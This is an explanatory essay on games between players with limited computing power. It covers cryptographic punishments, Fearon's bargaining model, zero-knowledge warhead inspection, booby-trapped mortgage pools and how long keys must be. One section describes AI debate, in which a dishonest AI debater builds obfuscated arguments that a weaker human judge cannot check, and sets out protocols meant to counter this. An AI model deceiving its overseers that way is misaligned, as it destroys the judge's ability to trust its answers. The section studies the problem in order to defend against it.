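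As in Minicrypt, guards who had exchanged a seed privately beforehand would need only a one-way function.

In *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, Gossner (1998) had already proved a folk theorem for efficient players who communicate in public. He assumed that a trapdoor function exists, a function that is hard to reverse without a secret key. In his theorem, the worst punishment a player can face is one that the others coordinate, so the guards can threaten a fine of 0.5 a round instead of 0.25.

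According to Halpern and colleagues, Gossner's results apply only to games without discounting, where later rounds count as much as earlier ones. In such a game, a target that took a million rounds to recover a permanent seed would still escape the punishment, because its losses in those rounds would not affect its long-run average payoff. In a single game of Chicken, by contrast, the advice needs to stay secret only until both players have moved, after which it is worthless.

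Halpern and colleagues also constructed a version in which the players keep punishments short enough that the punishers are willing to carry them out, and replace their keys often. They replace keys because, for any public key, there is a program with the matching private key built in, and a player that happened to switch to that program would profit. Replacing keys also limits how much a stronger target gains from breaking one, but it doesn't help if the target has a fast method that breaks them all.

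### Putting a price on computation

These equilibria assume limits on what players can compute. Another approach lets players compute whatever they like but charges them for it. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) illustrates this with a bet on whether a large odd number is prime. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Everyone would test the number if computation were free, but otherwise the test is worth doing only if it costs less than $1.

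The model gives each player its own cost function, so it can represent unequal players. If the test costs one player 10 cents and another $5, the first should take the bet and the second should decline, even though both could run the same efficient algorithm.

A game can also lose its equilibria when computation reduces players' payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose playing a fixed move reduces a player's payoff by 1 and randomising reduces it by 2. A player that randomises could avoid the larger reduction by playing a fixed best reply to its opponent's most likely move. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one can do better by switching. Halpern and Pass proved that when computation, including randomisation, doesn't reduce payoffs, an equilibrium exists under mild conditions on the game.

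*A Simple Model of Secure Public Communication* (Vartiainen, 2009) protects a conversation by making an eavesdropper prepare for more possibilities than the speakers do, without assuming that any problem is hard to solve. Alice and Bob want to choose the same action without Eve choosing it too, but Eve hears everything they say. They arrange n² actions in a square grid. Alice announces a random row, Bob announces a random column, and both choose the action where these meet. Alice knows her row in advance and Bob knows his column, so each needs to prepare for only the n announcements the other might make, while Eve has to prepare for all n² combinations.

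Suppose each player values success at 1 and loses 1/5,000 for each combination they prepare for. With n = 71 there are 5,041 combinations, so preparing for one gains Eve less than 1/5,000 on average, which is less than she loses by doing it. Alice and Bob each lose 71/5,000, or about 0.014. If preparation involved no loss for anyone, Eve could do whatever Alice or Bob does, and no public conversation could be secure. Any positive loss per combination, however small, is enough to protect Alice and Bob, and their total losses shrink towards zero as it falls.

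Vartiainen assumed that preparation takes all three players the same effort, but the calculation extends easily to unequal players. If Eve can prepare with 1/100 of the effort, Alice and Bob need n = 708, which lowers each one's payoff by about 0.14. If she can prepare with 1/10,000 of the effort, they need n = 7,072, which lowers each one's payoff by about 1.41, more than success is worth. The method stops being worthwhile once her advantage reaches a factor of about 5,000.

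The model also depends heavily on counting each combination separately toward Eve's computation. An Eve who understood how the grid worked could write a short program that finds the action for any row and column, which would probably take little more computation than Alice needs.

### Games in which more computing always helps

A player trying to guess an encrypted message can always improve its chances slightly by making more guesses, so it has no best strategy. Ignoring negligible gains solves the problem in this game, but Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, constructed a game in which the gains from extra computing are too large to ignore.

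In their game, both players receive a set of puzzles, each solved by inverting a one-way function, and whoever solves more is rewarded. For n = 1,024 there are ten puzzles, with hidden inputs of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 bits. Trying every input takes about n steps for the first puzzle, n² for the second and n³ for the third. If both players use strategies that take n³ steps, either can switch to one that takes n⁴ and solve another puzzle. The new strategy is still efficient, and the number of puzzles grows with n, so for large enough n there is always another puzzle to solve. If inverting the function takes exponential time, the game has no equilibrium in efficient strategies, not even an approximate one. Halpern and colleagues compare this to a computational arms race.

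Fixed limits on computation would end this race. If the best attack is to try every input, a player limited to n⁵ steps solves about two more puzzles than one limited to n³, and neither can do any better.

They also found a game with no equilibrium when both players have the same limit of T steps. The players first play matching pennies, then print as many characters as they can in their remaining steps, and whoever prints more gets a bonus of 1. Tossing a coin takes at least one step, so a player that tosses one can instead build a fixed best reply into its program and use the saved step to print another character. But matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed moves, so the whole game has none.

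A large enough gap in computing power restores the equilibrium. Suppose one player can run 1,000 steps and the other 100. The first gets the bonus whether or not it tosses a coin, and the second can't get it either way. Since randomising doesn't lose either player the bonus, they play matching pennies as usual.

### Discounting computing time

Economists often assume that people value a payoff less the longer they have to wait for it. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, applied this to computing time. They multiply the payoff of a player that takes t steps by (1 − δ)^t, where δ is smaller for a faster computer. If payoffs halve every second, δ is roughly 10^−6 for a computer that performs a million steps a second and 10^−12 for one that performs a trillion.

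Fortnow and Santhanam apply this model to a game in which Alice sends Bob a number and Bob wins if he can factor it. In traditional game theory, Bob always wins because he has unlimited time, but in practice one would expect Alice to win by choosing a large enough number. They proved that Bob wins in their model if an efficient algorithm can factor typical numbers. If no such algorithm exists, there are equilibria in which Alice gets a large payoff.

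The result holds even if Bob has the faster computer, provided that the players' discount rates are polynomially related, meaning that as technology improves, each player's speed stays within a fixed power of the other's. In the example the speeds are 10^6 and 10^12, so the faster is the square of the slower. If the faster speed outgrew every fixed power of the slower, Alice would need a stronger hardness assumption.

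Discounting also produces equilibria in some arms races. If two players each name a number and the larger one wins, there is no ordinary equilibrium, because either player could name a larger number. With discounting there is an equilibrium, but in it both players spend so long writing down enormous numbers that their payoffs fall to almost nothing.

### Polynomial gaps and fixed keys

The encrypted conversation, the secret punishment and the factoring game all still work when the players' computing power differs, provided the gap is polynomial and the keys are long enough. Even a trillionfold advantage in speed is within that limit.

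*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) represents a game that uses cryptography as an infinite sequence of games with longer and longer keys. In one example, a form of matching pennies, the first player uses a commitment scheme instead of a sealed envelope. An equilibrium of the envelope game gives an equilibrium of the sequence, provided both players are computationally efficient. Because the scheme is statistically binding, an opponent with unlimited computation could read the commitment and win every time.

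Real players play one game from this sequence, with a fixed key length. That length can matter a great deal under Fortnow and Santhanam's discounting. If a player performs a trillion steps a second and its payoff halves every second, it solves a problem that takes 2^40 steps in about 1.1 seconds and keeps 47% of its payoff. A problem that takes 2^50 steps needs about 19 minutes, and the payoff halves more than 1,100 times in that period.

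At a fixed length, the cryptography can also be worth using even if the chance of a break isn't negligible. In Chicken, let q be the probability that A reads B's advice before they move. B expects 10/3 − q from the encrypted conversation and 3 from a fair public coin toss, so it should prefer the conversation if q is below 1/3. The two guards should prefer their secret seed to separate coins if the probability that the target has recovered the seed is below 1/2. To apply either rule, the weaker side has to estimate the chance of a break with the key it actually uses, which the equilibrium theorems don't provide.

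## Hidden information in bargaining and trade

The two guards gain from their secret because the target can't read it. In a negotiation, though, a secret can leave both sides worse off, because parties that can't see each other's position may fail to reach a deal both would prefer to a fight.

### Why rational parties fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. In his example, two states can divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each. Both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

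More generally, if A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause losses of a to A and b to B, measured as shares of the prize, both would rather settle than fight if A gets a share between p − a and p + b. This range exists whenever war causes such losses, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling.

Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still fail to settle. One is a commitment problem, in which a state can't trust its rival to keep the deal, perhaps because the rival is growing stronger and will soon be able to demand more. The other is that states have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

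Asking the other side for this information doesn't help. If announcing "we will fight over this" led to smaller demands, every state would announce it, so the announcement would carry no information. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings believable by doing something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but such actions can themselves cause a war.

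### A bargaining model with a hidden cost

A simple version of Fearon's model shows how large a loss a secret can cause. A stronger party offers a weaker one a share x of a prize worth 1. If the weaker party refuses, they fight, and the stronger party gets 0.4. The weaker party gets 0.5 − c, where c is a loss that only the weaker party knows. The stronger party knows only that c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4.

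The weaker party accepts if x is at least 0.5 − c. For offers between 0.1 and 0.5, this happens with probability (x − 0.1)/0.4, so the stronger party expects

(1 − x) × (x − 0.1)/0.4 + 0.4 × (0.5 − x)/0.4.

The stronger party's expected payoff is highest at x = 0.35. The weaker party then refuses whenever c is below 0.15, so they fight with probability 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. Offering 0.5 would always avoid a fight, but it would leave the stronger party with 0.5 instead of the 0.556 it expects from offering 0.35.

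If the stronger party knew c, it would offer 0.5 − c and they would never fight. The stronger party would get 0.7 on average and the weaker party 0.3. When c is hidden, the weaker party averages 0.378, because a party with a high cost gets 0.35 when it would have settled for less. Hiding c therefore gives the weaker party 0.078 more and the stronger party 0.144 less, and fighting destroys the difference of 0.066.

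More computing power doesn't help the stronger party, because 0.35 is already the best offer for anyone who knows only the range of c. To do better, the stronger party would have to learn more about c, by breaking the encryption that protects it or by inferring it from the weaker party's behaviour.

In this model, the same offer leads to peace or a fight depending on a number the stronger party can't see. *War Is in the Error Term* similarly argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for real wars, so explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

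### Proving a claim without revealing anything else

Announcements fail in Fearon's model because lying carries no penalty. The weaker party could instead prove something about its cost, using the same cryptography that hides it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s.

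Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, give a simple example in which Alice proves to Bob that she knows the prime factors of a public number N. The proof works because square roots modulo N are easy to find with the factors and hard to find without them. With N = 77, the exchange might go like this.

1. Bob picks 9, squares it, and sends Alice the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 4.
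2. Alice uses the factors to find a square root of 4, say 2. She picks a random number, say 5, and sends Bob two squares. One is 5² = 25, and the other is 25 × 4 = 100, which leaves 23.
3. Bob chooses one of the two and asks for its square root.
4. Alice answers 5 for the first or 5 × 2 = 10 for the second, and Bob checks the answer by squaring it.

If Bob saw both answers, he could divide 10 by 5 to get 2, then use 9 and 2 to factor 77, as in Blum's coin toss. So in each round Alice picks a new random number and answers only one question.

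An impostor who doesn't know the factors can prepare an answer to either question, but not both, so each round exposes her with probability 1/2. After 20 rounds, her chance of going undetected is less than one in a million. Bob could have written a realistic record of the conversation by himself, by choosing his questions first and working backwards, so he learns nothing else from the conversation and the record wouldn't convince anyone else.

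If one-way functions exist, there is a zero-knowledge proof for any claim that has a short, checkable proof. Work by Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues on statistically hiding commitments also covers a version suited to a weaker prover, which reveals nothing even to a verifier with unlimited computing power. The verifier has to assume only that the prover can't break the scheme.

### What silence reveals

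If a party can prove favourable facts but doesn't, others will ask why. Suppose the quality of sellers' goods is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay the quality they expect. If nobody discloses anything, every seller gets 0.5. Sellers with quality above 0.5 would then prefer to prove it, leaving the silent sellers with an average quality of 0.25. Those above 0.25 would now prefer to disclose too, and this continues until only sellers with the worst goods have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling and usually credit the argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

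In the bargaining model, unravelling can hurt the weaker party. Suppose the stronger party treats silence as a sign of the highest cost and offers silent parties only 0.1. Then nobody gains by staying silent. If everyone proves their exact cost, there is no fighting, but the stronger party keeps everything saved by not fighting.

Zero-knowledge proofs give the weaker party a better option, because it can prove that its cost c is below some threshold without revealing c. Suppose it can prove that c is below 0.15, or below 0.025, and uses the stronger claim whenever it can. The stronger party's best offers, which everyone accepts, are then 0.5 to those who prove that c is below 0.025, 0.475 to those who prove only that it is below 0.15, and 0.35 to those who prove nothing.

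| What the weaker party proves | Chance of a fight | Weaker party's average | Stronger party's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 0.378 | 0.556 |
| Its exact cost | 0 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Only which thresholds it is below | 0 | 0.398 | 0.602 |

The thresholds leave both sides better off than secrecy if the stronger party reads any other disclosure sceptically. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games like this one, in which a party that reveals everything loses its whole gain. It finds that voluntary disclosure can achieve almost the same payoffs as an intermediary who knows the secret and chooses what to pass on. But in some equilibria, the party with the evidence does worse than if it had none to show, as in the second row. Being able to prove one's cost therefore helps only if the other side doesn't insist on full disclosure.

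The recipient of a true disclosure also has reason to be careful. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player always chooses the move with the best worst-case payoff. The opponent truthfully reveals how it will respond to one of the cautious player's moves, which changes that player's choice and raises the opponent's payoff from 2 to 3.

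### Facts that are dangerous to reveal

Some facts lose their value once the other side knows them. Before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even, provided Japan attacked at once. According to Fearon, the Japanese had better intelligence and knew more about their own army's reforms. If the Russians had accepted the Japanese estimate, they might have offered more in negotiations. But they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have helped Russia counter the plan.

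A zero-knowledge proof would not have solved this problem, even if somebody could have stated the merits of a war plan as a mathematical claim. Learning that Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once would have given Russia a reason to prepare for a surprise attack.

One response is to reveal a secret only after the other side has committed not to exploit it. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied agents that can disclose private information in this way, and gave conditions under which those agents can reach efficient agreements.

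In the bargaining model, the weaker party might offer to prove its exact cost if the stronger party first accepts a formula. Under the formula, each side would get what fighting would have given it, and the stronger party would also get 60% of what the two save by not fighting. The weaker party would average 0.42 and the stronger 0.58, so both would do better than under secrecy. A weaker party whose cost is above about 0.32 would prefer that nobody disclosed anything, but refusing the formula would now suggest that its cost is high.

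The formula needs enforcement, because a stronger party that has learned c would rather offer 0.5 − c. A commitment scheme can prevent that party from changing the wording of its promise, but can't make it keep the promise. This is Fearon's commitment problem, which can cause a fight even between parties with no secrets. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of his explanations for war to states racing to build artificial superintelligence, and treats commitment problems as the greater danger. Better ways of proving facts would do little to reassure a state that fears what its rival will demand after winning the race.

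### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

A proof about a committed number doesn't show that the number is true. The weaker party could commit to a false cost of 0.01 and correctly prove that the committed number is below 0.025. The proof is useful only if somebody the stronger party trusts, such as an auditor, has checked the number first.

Arms control has the same difficulty. Inspectors need to know that an item is a real warhead, but its owner wants them to learn nothing about the design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain their solution with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to prove that two bags hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice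 then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals match. If Alice had rigged one pair, the chance that Bob left it uninspected would be only one in ten.

The 2012 design replaces the marbles with neutrons. A source fires them through a reference warhead and the item under test, and an array of detectors behind each one counts those that arrive. Each detector starts from a secret random number, which is the same for the matching detector in the other array. It keeps only three bits of the count, so it returns to 0 after 7. If a detector behind the reference warhead starts at 5 and the measurement adds 4, it shows 1. As with the one-time pad, the inspector can't learn anything about the 4 from the 1. If the measurement of the tested item also adds 4, the matching detector shows 1 as well. If it adds 6, the detector shows 3, and the inspector sees a difference.

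In simulations by Glaser and colleagues, this method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of the plutonium with lead or plutonium dioxide.

In a later design, described in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, the owner preloads each detector array with the negative of the expected image. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total, such as 5,000, give or take about 70 from random variation. The inspector randomly pairs arrays with items, so an owner who has prepared a matching array for a fake has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues have since tested the general approach on real objects and shown that they could compare them without revealing sensitive information, according to Cosmos' *Fake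 nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

Marleau and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the proposal and pointed out that these tests show only that the items match. They could all be identical empty containers. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead he already trusts, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile, and somebody has to guard it between inspections.

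Failed tests also leak information. If the neutron source doesn't run, the inspector sees the whole preloaded negative, and a slight misalignment can show up as edges in the image. Parties can repeat a digital protocol many times, but each of these measurements could take tens of minutes to hours. An owner may not want every test to succeed. Marleau and colleagues mention Saddam Hussein, who said he wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons.

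### Planting bad assets in a public portfolio

A seller can also hide a fact in information that everybody can read. Fearon wanted explanations that assume full rationality, so he set aside disagreements that arise because one side handles complexity better than the other. Such differences are central to the model in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012).

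*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* starts from George Akerlof's lemons problem. A shorter article with the same title gives an example in which a working used car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is a worthless lemon. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $800, so owners of good cars won't sell unless they are willing to take $200 less, a difference called the lemon cost.

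Banks can reduce this problem for mortgages by pooling them. Suppose 100 mortgages each pay $1 million unless the borrower defaults, and an investor buys the right to the first $80 million. If each borrower independently defaults with probability 10%, the investor gets the full amount 99.9% of the time. If the bank knows the true rate is 15%, the investor still gets it about 93% of the time and rarely loses much. (The article's figure of 99.9% for this case is too high.) The bank's private information therefore matters less to this investor than to someone buying the whole pool.

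Arora and colleagues modeled a bank that sells thousands of such products and chooses which assets go into each. Good assets default with probability 1/2, and lemons always default. Each product pays a fixed amount unless defaults in its pool exceed a threshold, which the bank can set at three standard deviations above the expected number.

In a pool of 10,000 good assets, the average number of defaults is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the product fails above a threshold of 5,150 defaults, it fails about 0.1% of the time. Replacing 600 of the assets with lemons raises the average to 5,300 defaults and the failure rate to about 99.9%. The same increase in the failure rate takes about 6√D lemons in a pool of D assets, so larger pools need a smaller share of lemons.

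A dishonest bank concentrates the lemons (bad assets) in a group of pools, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap. Random assignment would spread them thinly.

Buyers can see which assets each product contains. They could draw a dot for each product and each class of assets, and a line wherever a product contains an asset from that class. The booby trap would be a group of products and a group of classes with unusually many lines between them. A buyer with unlimited time could find it by checking every possible group. But Arora and colleagues assume that, over a certain range of sizes, no efficient algorithm can tell a drawing with a planted group from a random one. Cryptographers have proposed a similar assumption as a basis for public-key encryption.

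The table applies the formulas to a market with a million asset classes and 100,000 products, each pooling 10,000 assets. The lemon cost without pooling is n.

| Type of product | Lemon cost if buyers can rule out a booby trap | Lemon cost if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | n | n |
| Pays all or nothing | 0.1n | 3.2n |
| Passes on only losses above the threshold | 0.001n | 0.03n |

All-or-nothing products built from other all-or-nothing products are even worse. Buyers may lose the entire payoff if they can't rule out a booby trap, but they lose almost nothing if they can.

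These formulas ignore constant factors, which could change the result at this size. Under the hardness assumption, the number of pools the bank can spoil is inversely proportional to the square of the number of lemons it puts in each. The formulas assume √D lemons per pool, but the example above needs six times as many, so the bank could spoil only 1/36 as many pools. That would reduce 3.2n to about 0.09n, slightly less than the cost with honest pools. The theorem shows how the danger grows as markets get larger, but it provides little information about any particular market. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that testing it against historical data might be difficult, partly because in some versions of the model buyers can't prove the tampering even after losing their money.

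Buyers' computational limits also hurt honest banks. In another example, a bank values its assets at 90% of what they are worth to buyers, and keeps a share of them to show its confidence. The bank loses 9% of what the portfolio would be worth without lemons if it sells nothing, and 6.23% if it sells without pooling. If it pools the assets, it loses 2.34% when buyers can rule out a booby trap and 8.54% when they can't, which is worse than selling without pooling.

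An honest bank can't easily prove that it hasn't concentrated lemons in some of its pools. It would need an ordinary proof to build a zero-knowledge one, and computer scientists doubt that there is a short proof that a graph contains no dense group. Arora and colleagues suggest payoff rules that a bank could manipulate only with many more lemons, which would make any planted group dense enough to find. Another possible remedy, at least within the model, is for the bank to fix its list of assets first, and then for the bank and buyers to assign them to pools using joint coin tosses like those in Blum's protocol. The bank then can't concentrate the lemons, and nobody has to search for them.

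A seller doesn't need more computing power than the buyer to hide what an asset is worth. Arora and colleagues imagine a contract that contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying two large primes can estimate the contract's value, but a buyer with far more computing power can't. A much more capable seller would also know more about which assets are lemons.

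### Obfuscated arguments in AI debate

A similar problem arises when a person has to judge arguments made by more capable AI systems. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge can't check a long argument, but the opposing system can point to a flawed step that is small enough for the judge to check.

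Beth Barnes and Christiano described an obstacle in 2020, which they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. It divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into a thousand ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the opponent can't say which claim is false. The dishonest debater doesn't know either. A judge who could check one range at random would find the error only one time in a thousand. (Here the judge could run the fast test too, but most disputed questions have no such test.)

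Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2023. It works for questions that an honest debater can settle with an efficient computation, if the judge can check any single step. The honest debater can follow the computation and point to a wrong step, even if its opponent has far more computing time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a later protocol that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover can gain only by showing that some estimates are too high or too low. If the prover can't efficiently tell the estimates from the true answers, its expected gain from a round is small. In the prime-number example, the estimator can give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor without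 knowing where the divisor is.

The protocol works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their claims. An honest debater's argument that a number is prime would fail this condition if it relied on a thousand claims, each saying that a different range contains no factors. If every claim is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 37%. The honest debater would have to find a more stable argument, and for some true claims there may not be one.

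## How much extra computing power a longer key offsets

The theorems about generators, commitments and equilibria hold when keys are long enough, but an agent has to pick a specific length. If the best attack is to try every key, the agent can calculate the length it needs with simple arithmetic.

### Each bit doubles the search

Galbraith's *Security levels in cryptography* gives the usual definition of a security level. A scheme has k bits of security if every attack that takes t steps and succeeds with probability ε satisfies t/ε ≥ 2^k. An attacker that takes 2^80 steps against a 128-bit scheme therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/2^48, or about one in 280 trillion.

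The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used modern cipher, has keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2^128 trials, but a search finds the right key after about half that many on average (Bernstein, 2015).

Suppose the laptop agent could test a billion keys a second, and the predictor a trillion times as many. In a year the predictor tries about 3 × 10^28 keys, which gives it one chance in 11 billion of finding a 128-bit seed. To have the same odds as against another laptop, the agent must add 40 bits to the seed, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. In general, log₂ A extra bits offset a predictor that is A times faster. The hybrid argument also divides a test's advantage by the number of moves, so an agent that wants the same margin for a whole game of 1,000 moves should add another 10 bits.

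If a billion agents run the same generator from different seeds, a predictor can check each guessed seed against all their recorded moves at once, so it finds one agent's seed about a billion times sooner than if it had a single target. Making each seed 30 bits longer offsets this advantage.

These extra bits add little work to encryption. Schneier (2009), in *The Doghouse*, reported that AES-256 is about 40% slower than AES-128, although it has 2^128 times as many keys. Another cipher, Threefish, ran slightly faster with a 1,024-bit key than with a 256-bit one. A company advertising a 49,152-bit key had claimed that, in other products, each added bit halved the speed of encryption. Schneier replied that encryption time grows only linearly with key length, and that a work factor of 2^49152 has no real meaning.

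### Comparison with AI computing

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If each operation could test one key, trying all 2^128 keys would take about 7 × 10^11 such runs. This understates the work, because testing a key takes many operations. Some developers may have done larger runs without publishing the figures, but a run ten times as large would offset only 3.3 bits of key length.

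An attacker could use every chip it has instead of one training run's worth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second at best. If each operation tested one key, those chips would need about 1.8 billion years to try every 128-bit key. *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine*, a 2026 article, gives a similar estimate of 9 billion years for all the world's bitcoin-mining hardware.

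Those figures assume that the hardware never improves. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate lets an attacker search keys about 2.3 bits longer each year. A single training run would reach 2^128 operations in about 17 years, and 2^256 about 55 years after that.

Growth seems unlikely to continue for that long. Epoch AI also reports that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Seventeen years at that rate would multiply it by about 900, and most of the remaining factor of more than 800 million would have to come from higher spending. A run that costs $1 million today would then cost over $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. Training runs also can't outgrow the total supply of chips indefinitely. Emberson, in *Global AI computing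 capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, or 1.7 bits.

### Energy and the limits of physics

In *Universal security*, Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé (2013) expressed key lengths as the amount of water that could be boiled with the energy needed to break them. They started from the 2009 factoring of a 768-bit number, which they estimated used enough energy to bring two Olympic swimming pools to the boil. The right-hand column of the table is for RSA, a public-key scheme. Anyone who can factor an RSA key's public number, called the modulus, can break the key.

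| Energy needed to break the scheme | AES-style key (bits) | RSA modulus (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Boil an Olympic swimming pool | 65 | 745 |
| Boil Lake Geneva | 90 | 1,440 |
| Boil all the water on Earth | 114 | 2,380 |
| Boil all the water on Earth 16,000 times | 128 | 3,064 |
| The sun's total output for a year | 140 | 3,730 |
| The mass-energy of the observable universe | 256 | 14,954 |

These comparisons depend on how efficient computers were at the time. Rolf Landauer proposed a more basic limit in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. An attacker that tries every key must at least count through them, and ordinary computers erase information as they count.

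At room temperature, 2^128 erasures need at least as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in 31 years. Boiling the oceans 16,000 times would take about 8 trillion times as much. Landauer's limit therefore leaves room for hardware to become about 8 trillion times (43 bits) more energy-efficient than the computers Lenstra and colleagues considered. This means the limits of today's engineering, rather than physics, keep a 128-bit key safe from exhaustive search.

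Schneier imagined an ideal counter running at 3.2 kelvins, roughly the temperature of empty space, and assumed that each bit change would use kT of energy. He calculated that a year of the sun's output could take the counter through every value of 187 bits, and a supernova through every value of 219 bits. Even at Landauer's slightly lower figure for each bit change, counting through every 256-bit key would take the energy of about 35 billion supernovae.

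Goldberg (2001), in *septillion operations per second*, objected that this argument doesn't cover reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and so could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit. Engineers have built only small reversible computers. But they too are subject to a limit that Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived from quantum mechanics and the equivalence of mass and energy, which allows a computer to process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. At this limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth could count to 2^256 in under two and a half minutes. Counting to 2^512 would take it more than 10^71 years, so an agent worried about such an opponent could use a 512-bit key.

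### Quantum search

A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm can find one key among N in about (π/4)√N steps, while an ordinary search needs N/2 trials on average. For a 128-bit key, that is about 1.4 × 10^19 steps instead of 1.7 × 10^38.

The computer starts with a superposition of all the keys, in which each key has a number called its amplitude. The square of the amplitude is the probability that a measurement will give that key. Each step flips the sign of the right key's amplitude, then reflects every amplitude about the average.

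With four keys, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Flipping the sign of the right key's amplitude makes it −1/2, which lowers the average of the four to 1/4. Reflecting each amplitude a about that average changes it to 2 × 1/4 − a, which is 0 for the three wrong keys and 1 for the right one, so a single step finds the key with certainty. With more keys, each step raises the right key's amplitude by a smaller amount.

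*Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC* (Jaques, Naehrig and colleagues, 2019) traces the common advice to double the length of keys to this square-root speed-up. No quantum search that only tests candidate keys can do better than Grover's. But the advice doesn't account for how little Grover's algorithm gains from being split among machines. In the early steps, the right key's amplitude grows in proportion to the number of steps, so its probability grows with the square of that number. A machine that runs half as many steps has only a quarter of the chance of success, so finishing in half the time takes four machines. A trillion machines running Grover's algorithm therefore finish only a million times sooner than one machine, whereas they would finish an ordinary search a trillion times sooner.

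If each quantum computer has time for 2^40 steps, finding a 128-bit key takes about 170 trillion of them, for a total of 2 × 10^26 steps. Valsorda argues in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* that quantum computers give users no reason to lengthen these keys. According to daily.dev's summary, he estimates that finding one would take 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel for a decade.

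An agent that expects a far stronger opponent might still want a 256-bit key, because estimates of the computation an attack requires can fall. *Applying Grover's algorithm to AES* (Grassl, Langenberg and colleagues, 2015) gave detailed circuits for the key search, and official estimates of the number of operations were based on them. Four years later, Jaques and colleagues designed better circuits for the same algorithm, which reduced those estimates by a factor of 2,000 to 8,000.

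The US standards agency NIST suggests 2^96 as an upper limit on the number of sequential operations in a quantum attack. A quantum computer with atom-sized components and signals travelling at the speed of light could perform roughly that many in a thousand years. Even if each Grover step took only one operation, finding a 256-bit key within that limit would require about 10^19 such machines running in parallel.

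### Factoring

Against RSA, the best methods for ordinary computers are sub-exponential, meaning that their running time grows faster than any fixed power of the key length but more slowly than 2^k. Lenstra and colleagues estimate the work of factoring a k-bit number as proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln 2^k)^(1/3) × (ln ln 2^k)^(2/3)).

Lengthening an RSA key from 768 to 1,024 bits multiplies the work of factoring its modulus by only about 1,200, while adding 256 bits to an AES-style key would multiply the work of a brute-force search by 2^256.

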